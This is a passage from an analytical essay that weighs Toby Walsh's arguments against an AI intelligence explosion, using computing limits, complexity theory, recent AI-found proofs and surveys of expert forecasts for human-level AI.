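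The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a much higher limit in 2000. In quantum mechanics, a system needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, which shortens as its energy increases. A system with energy *E* can make at most 2*E*/πħ such changes a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A kilogram of matter contains 9×10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's *E* = *mc*², so it can perform at most 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations a second. That is about 119 doublings above the estimate for the brain. Reaching the limit would take nearly 240 years at one doubling every two years, or about ten years at one a month.

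Nobody knows how to build such a computer. It would have to use all of its mass as energy for computing, and would resemble a nuclear explosion more than a laptop. Landauer's limit is therefore a better guide to machines people might build.

Both limits apply to computation, and as Walsh's example of the fast-thinking dog illustrates, more computation doesn't always mean more intelligence. Intelligence could stop improving long before computation reaches either limit. In his earlier paper, Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers (draughts), which Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved in 2007. Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no future machine can play better than a program that already plays perfectly. Science and AI research have no such known endpoint, but we don't know how much better machines could get at either.

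### Dunbar's number

Walsh uses Dunbar's number as an example of a limit that emerges from a complex system. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that monkey and ape species with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, tended to live in larger social groups. Extending the trend to humans gave groups of about 150. Walsh puts the limit at between 100 and 250 stable relationships, and suggests that intelligence may have similar limits.

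Dunbar's number is a statistical estimate from other primates, so it is much weaker evidence than a physical constant such as the speed of light, which is the same for every machine. When Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer methods in 2021, one of their 95 percent ranges ran from 4 to 520 people, too wide to support any particular limit. The primate trend also links bigger brains to bigger groups, so if it applied to machines at all, adding hardware would raise the limit.

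People have also got around their own limit by using writing, laws and money to cooperate in states of many millions, none of which required a larger brain. Walsh is right that intelligence might have a limit nobody has noticed, but he doesn't name a candidate.

### Yampolskiy on physical limits

Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be so far away that machines would never reach them in practice, in which case the limits would have no effect on what looks to us like an intelligence explosion. This reply is sound. Walsh's singularity requires machines to exceed human intelligence by orders of magnitude, and a thousandfold gain takes only ten doublings. The physical limits on computing leave room for that, even on fairly pessimistic assumptions. But the limit on intelligence itself might be lower, so the reply removes a reason for doubt without showing that a runaway would take machines far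 beyond human intelligence.

Yampolskiy also suggests that physical constants may be changing, and that intelligence might improve more slowly than they do, so that machines would never catch up with the limits. He compares this to the expansion of the universe, in which some regions move apart faster than light and a traveller could never reach the edge. This reply is poor because it requires intelligence to improve extremely slowly, which is the opposite of runaway growth. Comparisons of atomic clocks show that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes by less than about one part in 10¹⁷ a year, if at all.

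### Problems that outgrow computers

The computational complexity argument is about the problems machines have to solve. A standard example is satisfiability, Walsh's own field. A formula has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false". The problem is to find out whether any combination of values meets every condition. There are 2ⁿ combinations, and in the worst case a program that tries them one by one has to go through them all. The table shows how long this takes at a billion combinations a second.

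| Variables | Combinations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 60 | 1.2×10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 1.3×10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Doubling the computer's speed adds one variable to the largest formula the program can search in a given time, because 2 × 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹. A millionfold speedup adds about 20. If computers doubled in speed every year, the limit would grow by one variable a year, so exponential progress in hardware would bring only linear progress on the problem. Even Lloyd's kilogram of matter, running since the Big Bang, could have searched a formula with at most about 227 variables.

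Trying every order in which to visit *n* cities is worse still, because it takes *n*! steps (1 × 2 × 3 × … × *n*). Going from 100 cities to 101 without taking longer requires a computer 101 times as fast, or nearly seven more doublings in speed. Walsh writes that exponential growth in performance is inadequate for "super-exponential" algorithms like this one.

*Worst-case complexity* describes how the number of steps grows for the hardest inputs of each size *n*. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm can solve even its hardest cases in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For problems in the class NP, a proposed solution is easy to check but may be hard to find. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose you want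 to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. You could easily check a list of 300 names, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

An efficient algorithm for this problem, for satisfiability or for any of tens of thousands of others would give efficient algorithms for all of them. Most experts believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

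No algorithm can solve an undecidable problem, however long it runs. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a program H that always got this right. They could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop, which is impossible, so H can't exist. Alan Turing proved a result of this kind in 1936, and it holds however fast computers become.

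Walsh adds that some problems are hard to solve even approximately. For example, a museum might want a guard at one or both ends of every corridor, using as few guards as possible. A simple method is to pick a corridor with no guard at either end, put guards at both ends, and repeat until every corridor is covered. The corridors picked share no ends, so any plan needs a separate guard for each, and the method uses at most twice the minimum. Nobody has found an efficient method that guarantees a lower multiple, such as 1.99 times the minimum, for every possible museum.

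### Gwern Branwen's reply, premise by premise

Walsh acknowledges that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, and that AI often uses heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work, on problems that are intractable in the worst case. He answers that heuristics have limits too. But the cases that come up in practice can be far easier than the worst case.

One example in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, comes from a 2012 paper on automated planning. A program found a plan for a set of satellites by solving a formula with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer couldn't have solved it by trying every combination. The program succeeded because real planning problems have structure that lets a solver rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

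Branwen's essay is a reply to several writers who used complexity theory to argue that AI will have only modest effects. He reconstructs their reasoning as a chain of premises:

1. Most tasks an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard classes such as NP.
2. Such tasks can be solved only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than others can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
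5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

The conclusion is that even many AI systems together would change little. Branwen considers every one of these premises questionable or false.

Premise 1 treats ordinary tasks as if they required a perfect answer to every possible case. Branwen points out that an algorithm can avoid this by using randomness, specialising in the inputs it is likely to get, or settling for a nearly optimal answer. People can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that robots always know where they are. The same examples count against premise 2. Researchers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible.

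Branwen responds to premise 3 by observing that complexity theory, by design, leaves out how fast a particular computer or program runs. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ greatly in how much they get done, and the more capable one may also get more hardware. This is convincing for problems whose difficulty grows moderately. A millionfold advantage lets an agent solve cases a thousand times as large if a problem takes *n*² steps, but it adds only 20 to *n* if the problem takes 2ⁿ steps, so premise 3 is true for problems of the second kind.

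Premise 4 leaves out how much a small advantage can be worth. A delivery company that saves 1 or 2 percent on its routes can do much better than its competitors when profit margins are only a few percent. Branwen also points out that a human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 1,200 times as many as a mouse's 71 million. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but humans still ended up in control of the planet.

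Branwen illustrates the problem with premise 5 using chess ratings. In 2016, the program Komodo's rating and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating implied that Komodo would score 94 percent against him. If we treat that as the chance of winning each game, ignoring draws, Komodo would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Small advantages can therefore add up over a long series of decisions.

The possibility of copying AI systems undermines the last step of the argument, which goes from single systems to all of them together. Millions of simulated human minds would transform society even though they could solve only the classes of problems that people can.

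### Does a runaway need the worst case?

Much of Branwen's essay doesn't touch Walsh, who expects superhuman AI and thinks its effects will be large. Walsh's argument needs a narrower claim, that designing more intelligent machines is itself a problem whose difficulty outruns the machines. (The complexity brake, despite its name, doesn't rely on complexity theory.)

One of Branwen's targets, the writer Ramez Naam, did make a claim like this. Naam supposed that designing an intelligence of level *n* takes effort proportional to *n*². An AI twice as intelligent as its designers could then reach only level √2, or about 1.41, which is 70 percent of its own level. Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself and get 100 percent. He adds that an explosion doesn't have to continue forever, any more than a runaway train has to reach the speed of light. That is a fair reply to anyone who worries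 about losing control, but Walsh defined the singularity as exponential growth, so an AI that escaped human control without growing exponentially wouldn't count.

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that training even a network of three artificial neurons is NP-complete, if training means finding weights that fit all the data whenever such weights exist. Companies nevertheless train networks with many billions of weights, because they only need weights that work well. Designers can avoid undecidability in a similar way. No algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether that program would be more intelligent than its designer, but a designer needs to find only one that is, and can test the candidates. These replies mean that complexity theory gives no particular reason to expect improvements to stop, though they don't show that improvements will continue.

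Dangerous tasks don't usually require solving worst cases either. In a passage Branwen quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that robots trying to defeat humanity would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people have. Cryptography is the main exception, because its designers choose hard cases. A 128-bit key has 3.4×10³⁸ possible values, too many for any realistic computer to try. But attackers often don't need to solve the mathematical problem. Branwen describes how the US National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the mail, exploited software bugs and obtained keys through legal orders.

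In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow asks what an efficient algorithm for all NP problems would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't do today by other means. He says examples are running out.

### Quantum computers and hypercomputation

Walsh limits his argument to traditional computers. Yampolskiy replies that other kinds, such as quantum computers or an undiscovered form of "hypercomputation", would avoid most of these limits.

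Quantum computers would solve some problems with a special structure, such as factoring large numbers, vastly faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. But for an unstructured search over *n* yes-or-no variables, the best possible quantum method takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps instead of 2ⁿ, so each doubling in speed lets it handle two more variables instead of one. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although it may take exponentially longer, so any problem that is undecidable for one is undecidable for the other.

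Hypercomputation means computing something that no ordinary computer could, even with unlimited time. Most proposals would require infinite precision or infinitely many steps in a finite time. Lloyd's limit rules out the latter for any machine with finite energy, and nobody has built a device that avoids it. In a 2005 survey that Yampolskiy cites, Aaronson considered proposals for solving NP-complete problems with soap bubbles, quantum effects and time travel, and found none that looked practical.

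Yampolskiy's other reply is better. He says that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve undecidable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Humans can't solve the halting problem either, and nobody concludes from this that humans aren't intelligent.

### AI systems and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In February 2016, the month Walsh presented his paper, Fortnow wrote a post called *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He explained that theorists lack the tools to prove that most of these problems are hard, so they rely on unproved assumptions. He said nobody could be completely confident of some of these, including the strong exponential-time hypothesis and the unique games conjecture, but he didn't expect anyone to disprove them in the near future. In October 2026, AI systems disproved the strong exponential-time hypothesis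 and proved the unique games conjecture.

The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is about 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition involves three variables. People had found algorithms that solve 3-SAT with *n* variables in about 1.3ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ, but that is still exponential. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesized that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some constant *c* above zero. If so, each doubling of computing power would let a machine handle at most about 1/*c* more variables. Under the strong version, SETH, the number of steps needed would get arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as the number of variables in each condition grows.

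On 26 October, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that ETH is false. Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The algorithm's running time is still 2 raised to a power, but that power is a constant times *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so in the long run each doubling of computing power adds more variables than the last. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, the fraction is 1 when *n* is 65,536 and falls to a half only when *n* is about 10⁷⁷.

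Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, producing 14 million tokens of text in the process. Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

SETH fails along with ETH, and many other results lose their support. For example, theorists had used ETH to argue that trying every group of *k* people is essentially the best possible way to find *k* mutual friends. Fortnow points out that such conclusions may still be true but now need a different argument.

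OpenAI's algorithm has almost no practical effect on machine intelligence. Stefan Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster of its two versions tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input. Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the methods that practical solvers already use.

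The new 3-SAT algorithm also doesn't help with NP problems in general. Translating a travelling-salesman problem into 3-SAT produces a formula with many more variables than the original has cities. If *n* cities became *n*² variables, for instance, the new algorithm would be slower than existing travelling-salesman methods, which take about 2ⁿ steps. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would settle P versus NP, but the new one is far slower than that, and the question is still open.

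The proof of the unique games conjecture strengthens Walsh's claim that some problems are hard even to approximate. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October with hundreds of other manuscripts, which Fortnow describes in *Open No More* (2026). Together with earlier work by Subhash Khot and Oded Regev, it means that in the museum problem, guaranteeing a number of guards below twice the minimum by any fixed margin is as hard as solving any problem in NP. But the result concerns guarantees that hold for every museum, and a good heuristic may do much better in a real one.

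If AI can overturn one belief about hardness, it might overturn others, but Fortnow doubts that it will settle P versus NP. He believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because a proof would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm. A reader of his blog replied that proving the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, also required ruling out every denser arrangement, and people eventually did it. Fortnow has underestimated AI before. In 2022 he thought a system that could fill in the details of his proofs was a long way off, and he admits he didn't imagine that AI would be finding the proofs itself within five years.

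Even a proof that P ≠ NP would do little to strengthen Walsh's argument. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could be true while solvers and neural networks still work well on the problems people care about.

### The Riemann hypothesis and undecidability

Undecidability doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, so no new algorithm can remove it. But it applies to whole families of questions, and an individual question in one of those families, such as the Riemann hypothesis, may still have an answer that someone can prove.

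Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns how the prime numbers are distributed (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the hypothesis is true if and only if, for every positive whole number *n*, the divisors of *n* add up to no more than H + e^H × ln H, where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The divisors of 12, for example, add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.3.

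A program could check 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop if it finds a number that breaks the rule. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if this program never stops, so proving the hypothesis would answer one case of the halting problem. Running the program can't prove the hypothesis, because however many numbers it has checked, a later one might break the rule.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that it was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic. We therefore know that the imaginary program will run forever.

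This doesn't contradict Turing, who proved that no single method works for every program. It shows that his theorem implies little about what a machine can achieve on a particular problem. Finding a proof can take any amount of time and ingenuity, but a computer can mechanically check one that is written in full detail. An AI system can therefore keep searching and confirm a proof when it finds one, although it may have no way to determine that it will never find one. OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10 percent of the open problems it tried, and no general method can determine which of the rest have a proof that the system could find with more time.

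## The survey of experts, and what it can show

One way to estimate when machines will match people, and what is likely to happen after that, is to ask the researchers who build AI systems, since we can't work it out from physics or complexity theory. Walsh did this only after making his case against the singularity. In his 2016 paper, he cites no survey and supports his estimate that superhuman AI is 30 or 40 years away only by remarking that many of his colleagues agree.

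Walsh ran his survey from 20 January to 5 February 2017. He posted the results that June in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017), and a journal version came out in 2018. His book *2062*, also published in 2018, is named after the year by which the experts he surveyed gave machines an even chance of matching people.

### Why Walsh ran it

Walsh wanted to check a survey from 2012 and 2013 whose respondents he thought included too many enthusiasts. The survey, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asked people working in AI to name the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning a computer able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers of the 170 people who replied were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Müller and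 Bostrom's summary puts the 50 percent chance less precisely, at around 2040 to 2050.

Of the 170, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, a specialised field that aims to build machines with broad, human-like abilities. Most AI research in those years had narrower aims, such as playing Go or reading mammograms. People who work on general intelligence probably think it is achievable fairly soon, and this group did give earlier dates than the others. They were also more likely to reply, at 64 percent against 31 percent overall. Only 29 of the 170 were among the 100 most cited researchers in AI. Walsh guessed that experts in AI and robotics who didn't specialise in general intelligence would be more cautious.

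Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had the same suspicion. In March 2016, a month after Walsh's talk in Phoenix, he wrote to 193 Fellows of the AAAI, the association whose conference had hosted the talk. Eighty replied, including Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks. Etzioni asked when "we" would achieve superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. None chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never.

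Walsh found these results hard to compare with Müller and Bostrom's because the question was different and the answer options were so coarse. The third option, "more than 25 years", is a particular problem because it covered both people who agreed with Kurzweil's date of 2045, then 29 years away, and people who expected to wait a thousand years. Etzioni published the poll under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", although he had asked the Fellows about dates rather than threats.

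### What he asked, and what people answered

Most of Walsh's survey was about jobs. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, had estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at risk of automation within two decades. They trained a program on 70 occupations that a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers had labelled by hand, then used it to classify 702 occupations. The estimate depended heavily on those 70 labels, so Walsh asked many more people to label the same occupations.

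Walsh surveyed three groups. The first was 200 researchers who had published papers at two selective AI conferences. The second was 101 robotics experts, who were either Fellows of a professional society or had published at a leading robotics conference. The third was 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. These readers had followed a link in an article about Libratus, a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players.

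In each of the first seven questions, Walsh listed ten occupations and asked which were likely to be automated in the next two decades. He began with the occupations that were easiest for Frey and Osborne's program to classify, hoping people wouldn't give up early. The eighth and last question repeated Müller and Bostrom's question about HLMI. The table shows the median years predicted for HLMI and the average number of occupations that people considered at risk.

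| Group | People | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Occupations at risk, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 31.1 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 29.0 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | 36.5 |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | not asked |

The two groups of experts gave similar answers, and the difference of two occupations could be due to chance. The date by which readers gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving was more than twenty years earlier than the experts' date, and readers considered more jobs at risk. Readers and experts disagreed most about economists, whom 39 percent of readers but only 12 percent of experts expected machines to replace. The figures for technical writers were 54 and 31 percent. Walsh sided with the experts on technical writers, arguing that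 programs could write short news reports but were a long way from writing detailed technical documents. Language models have since made his reassurance look premature.

People who expected HLMI later also tended to list fewer occupations as at risk of automation, so their answers were at least consistent. Walsh concluded that society may have more time to prepare than the public fears, and that public expectations may need "to be dampened". He had also questioned Müller and Bostrom's sample, and he found that their respondents' dates were closer to his readers' than to his experts'.

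### Where 2062 comes from

Both versions of the survey give 2061 for the AI experts and 2065 for the robotics experts, and neither mentions 2062. Walsh explained the title in BETA's *How will artificial intelligence shape our future?* (2020), a podcast from the Australian government's behavioural economics team. He said that 2062 was the median estimate of 300 colleagues, 8 percent of whom had said never. In an interview for Baku magazine, he told the science writer Michael Brooks that he also chose 2062 because his daughter will be as old that year as he was at the time of the interview. DW's *Artificial intelligence* (2019) mentions only the daughter.

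Walsh probably combined his two groups of experts, 301 people in all. The average of 2061 and 2065, weighted by group size, is 2062.3. The same calculation for a 90 percent chance gives 2112.0, and a review on Mal Warwick on Books quotes the year 2112 from *2062*. (The review wrongly says that Walsh polled 500 professionals.) The median of a combined group isn't always the weighted average of the separate medians, but two matches make the explanation convincing.

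The experts' median of 2062 is an estimate, because they could choose only from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". For the even chance, fewer than half chose 2050 or earlier and more than half chose 2075 or earlier, so the middle expert chose 2075. Walsh then estimated where between 2050 and 2075 the median would fall if people's real expectations were spread evenly across those years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 38 percent chose 2050 or earlier and another 25 percent chose 2075. The halfway point of the group is then 12/25 of the way through the 2075 answers, so the estimated median is 12/25 of the way from 2050 to 2075, which is 2062.

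This is a standard method, but it can't show which year each person had in mind. Someone who expected HLMI in 2060 might have rounded down to 2050, and someone who expected it in 2085 might have rounded down to 2075. The survey supports "some time between 2050 and 2075, or a little later" much better than a particular year.

The dates for a 90 percent chance are even less reliable. The medians for both groups of experts, 2109 and 2118, fall after the last dated option, 2100, so they couldn't be estimated from dates on either side. Walsh must have assigned some year to "after 2100", but he doesn't state which, and a different choice would have moved both medians. The answers show only that fewer than half of the experts in each group expected a 90 percent chance of HLMI by 2100.

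Walsh has also described the results as more cautious than they were. In the extract from *2062* on Scroll.in, he writes that he and most of his colleagues think it will be "at least half a century" before computers match humans. Half a century from 2018 is 2068, and by his own estimate of the median, more than half of the experts had predicted an even chance of human-level AI before then. Walsh (2021), in *The World in 2062*, cites the book for the claim that most AI researchers, himself included, think it might take between 50 and 100 years, or until 2071 to 2121. In five years his own forecast had moved from superhuman AI by about the middle of the century to human-level AI some decades after that.

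### Who answered, and in what order

The readers of The Conversation chose to take part, and had just read about a program beating professional poker players and about Frey and Osborne's report on jobs. That reading may have made them expect faster progress. Walsh labels them "Public" in his charts, but 85 percent of the site's readers have a degree and 40 percent reported an income of at least $100,000, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public at large thinks.

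Walsh also reports the number of readers inconsistently, giving 548 responses in the text but 473 readers in his table of occupations. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, says in its summary, *Walsh 2017 survey*, that the reason is unclear. Perhaps 75 people gave up before they had classified all the occupations. If so, they may also have missed the HLMI question, which came last. This probably doesn't change the overall result, because the gap between readers and experts is large, but we can't be sure how many readers the dates are based on.

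Walsh doesn't report how many experts he invited, although he criticized Müller and Bostrom partly for a low response rate. He sent questionnaires to roboticists until at least 100 had replied. Researchers with strong views may have been more willing to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people optimistic about the field. Avoiding specialists in general intelligence reduces this problem, but everyone who publishes at an AI conference has already decided that AI is worth working on.

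Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) took more care over this in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, 21 percent of those contacted. The invitation didn't mention the survey's subject, and the team compared those who replied with a random sample of those who hadn't. The two groups were broadly similar, although those who replied had fewer citations and slightly less experience.

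Their survey also suggests that Walsh's results may depend on how he asked his question, as well as on who replied. They asked some people directly when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others first about particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then about all occupations. The two milestones are nearly the same, but the median forecast for an even chance was 40 years away in the first group and 90 in the second, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which reports the answers in more detail.

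Unlike Müller and Bostrom's experts, Walsh's had considered 70 occupations before they reached the question about HLMI. Thinking about so many jobs may have made complete automation seem further away. If so, the later dates don't show that Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. Walsh's readers answered the same questions as his experts, so the order can't explain their earlier dates, though the poker article might have made HLMI seem closer. Walsh could have tested the effect of the order by asking half of each group about HLMI first.

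The wording of the question also affects the forecasts. Walsh gave people a probability and asked for a year. When Grace and colleagues gave respondents a year and asked for a probability, the forecasts were consistently later. Where researchers had taken their first degree made an even bigger difference. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74.

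Grace and colleagues found Walsh's results somewhat reassuring. Their respondents' median date for a 50% chance was 2057, close to the 2061 and 2065 from his experts, and they described his question as almost identical to theirs. But they also said his milestone was easier. Walsh asked when machines could do most professions as well as a typical person, while they asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. His milestone should come first, but his experts put it later, so the two surveys agree less than their dates suggest.

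### The question he left out

Even if the answers to Walsh's survey were accurate, we would learn little from them about the singularity, because he asked when human-level AI would arrive, not whether runaway improvement would follow. Someone who answered 2062 might have expected machines to improve rapidly in 2063, to improve slowly for another century, or to stop improving altogether.

In *2062*, Walsh introduces the singularity as one reason for believing that machines will reach human level "or even superhuman-level intelligence quickly". The claim about superhuman intelligence is fair, but most versions of the argument start with a machine that is already about as intelligent as people, so they give no reason to expect such a machine soon. A long wait for human-level AI would not be evidence either way about whether a runaway would follow.

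The omission is surprising, because Müller and Bostrom had asked about this. After their question about HLMI, they asked people to assume it existed and estimate how likely it was that machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. The median answers were 10 percent and 75 percent. Walsh repeated only the first question, perhaps because his survey was about employment.

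In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked three questions about an intelligence explosion, which they repeated in two later surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The table gives the dates by which respondents gave each milestone an even chance, then their median probabilities for what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

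| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Machines vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Machines vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Technological progress dramatically faster within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Technological progress dramatically faster within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |

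(The 2061 in the first row combines both ways of asking the question, which is why it differs from the 2057 that Grace and colleagues compared with Walsh's figures.)

Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, researchers' expected date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years closer, but their median probabilities of an intelligence explosion didn't change. They evidently treat the two questions as separate, which is further reason not to use an answer to one as evidence about the other.

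The third question asked respondents to rate the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up further improvements, and technological progress could be more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2016, 29 percent of respondents considered this likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 percent gave it about an even chance, and 50 percent thought it unlikely. The median answer in 2022 and 2023 was "about even chance".

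In *2062* Walsh writes that people who believe in the singularity are "tellingly" not usually AI researchers but futurists or philosophers. The 2016 survey only partly supports this. Its respondents had published at the field's leading conferences, and while most didn't expect an intelligence explosion, more than a quarter found the argument for one convincing.

The typical researcher seems to think that machines are unlikely to become vastly better than people within two years of reaching the human level, but at least as likely as not to do so within thirty. The two-year answers fit Walsh's description of a runaway as improbable. Their median was 10 percent, with a quarter of the researchers giving 1 percent or less and another quarter giving at least 25 percent. The thirty-year answers are closer to the view of Chalmers, whose argument requires machines to go from just above the human level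 to far above it within decades.

None of the survey questions is quite about a singularity in Walsh's sense. A runaway in intelligence could produce each of the outcomes the experts were asked about, but so could other things. A machine counted as vastly better than people if it was vastly more capable *or* vastly cheaper, so one that was no more intelligent than its human competitors could qualify on price. A machine could become vastly more capable within two years without redesigning itself, if companies spent more on computing. Technological progress could speed up tenfold if there were suddenly a billion tireless engineers of ordinary ability.

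Researchers know the technology well, but forecasting is a different skill, so it is also unclear why their opinions should count as evidence. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a long study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. A third of their respondents in 2016 said they had thought little or very little about when machines would outperform people. Some answers were also hard to reconcile. People who named years gave machines an even chance of doing *every* task within 40 years, but an even chance of doing an AI researcher's work, which is one of those tasks, within 50 years.

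This last inconsistency matters for predicting a runaway, because automating AI research would start one. Researchers who think their own jobs will be among the last to be automated will expect any feedback to begin late. By 2023, AI researcher was the only one of the survey's four occupations that respondents expected machines to take over sooner than respondents had expected in 2016.

### Forecasts since 2017

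The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports their answers from April and May. The milestone they forecast was an AI system that outperforms the top tenth of human professionals on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

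The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters gave the same overall chance and a median date of 2047.

These dates look much earlier than Walsh's 2061 partly because they leave out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that included, the overall chance reaches 50 percent in the year when the chance assuming it does happen reaches 62.5 percent, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the 50 percent date of 2050 and the 75 percent date of 2065, or about 2057. The calculation is rough, because it mixes median answers from different people. It suggests that the experts of 2026 put the even chance only four to eight years earlier than Walsh's experts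 had, though for a different milestone. The system would have to beat the best professionals rather than match typical ones, which is harder, but it would not have to do physical work, which makes the milestone easier.

The panel's results also make it harder to generalise from Walsh's readers, who had clicked on a link in an article about AI. In 2017 these readers expected much faster progress than the experts did, and Walsh based his advice to dampen expectations on their answers. In 2026 the panel forecast when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80 percent success rate. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. This time the public expected slower progress than the experts did, but the questions in the two surveys differed, so the public may not have changed its mind.

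We can now check some of the shorter-term forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the prospects for AI, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

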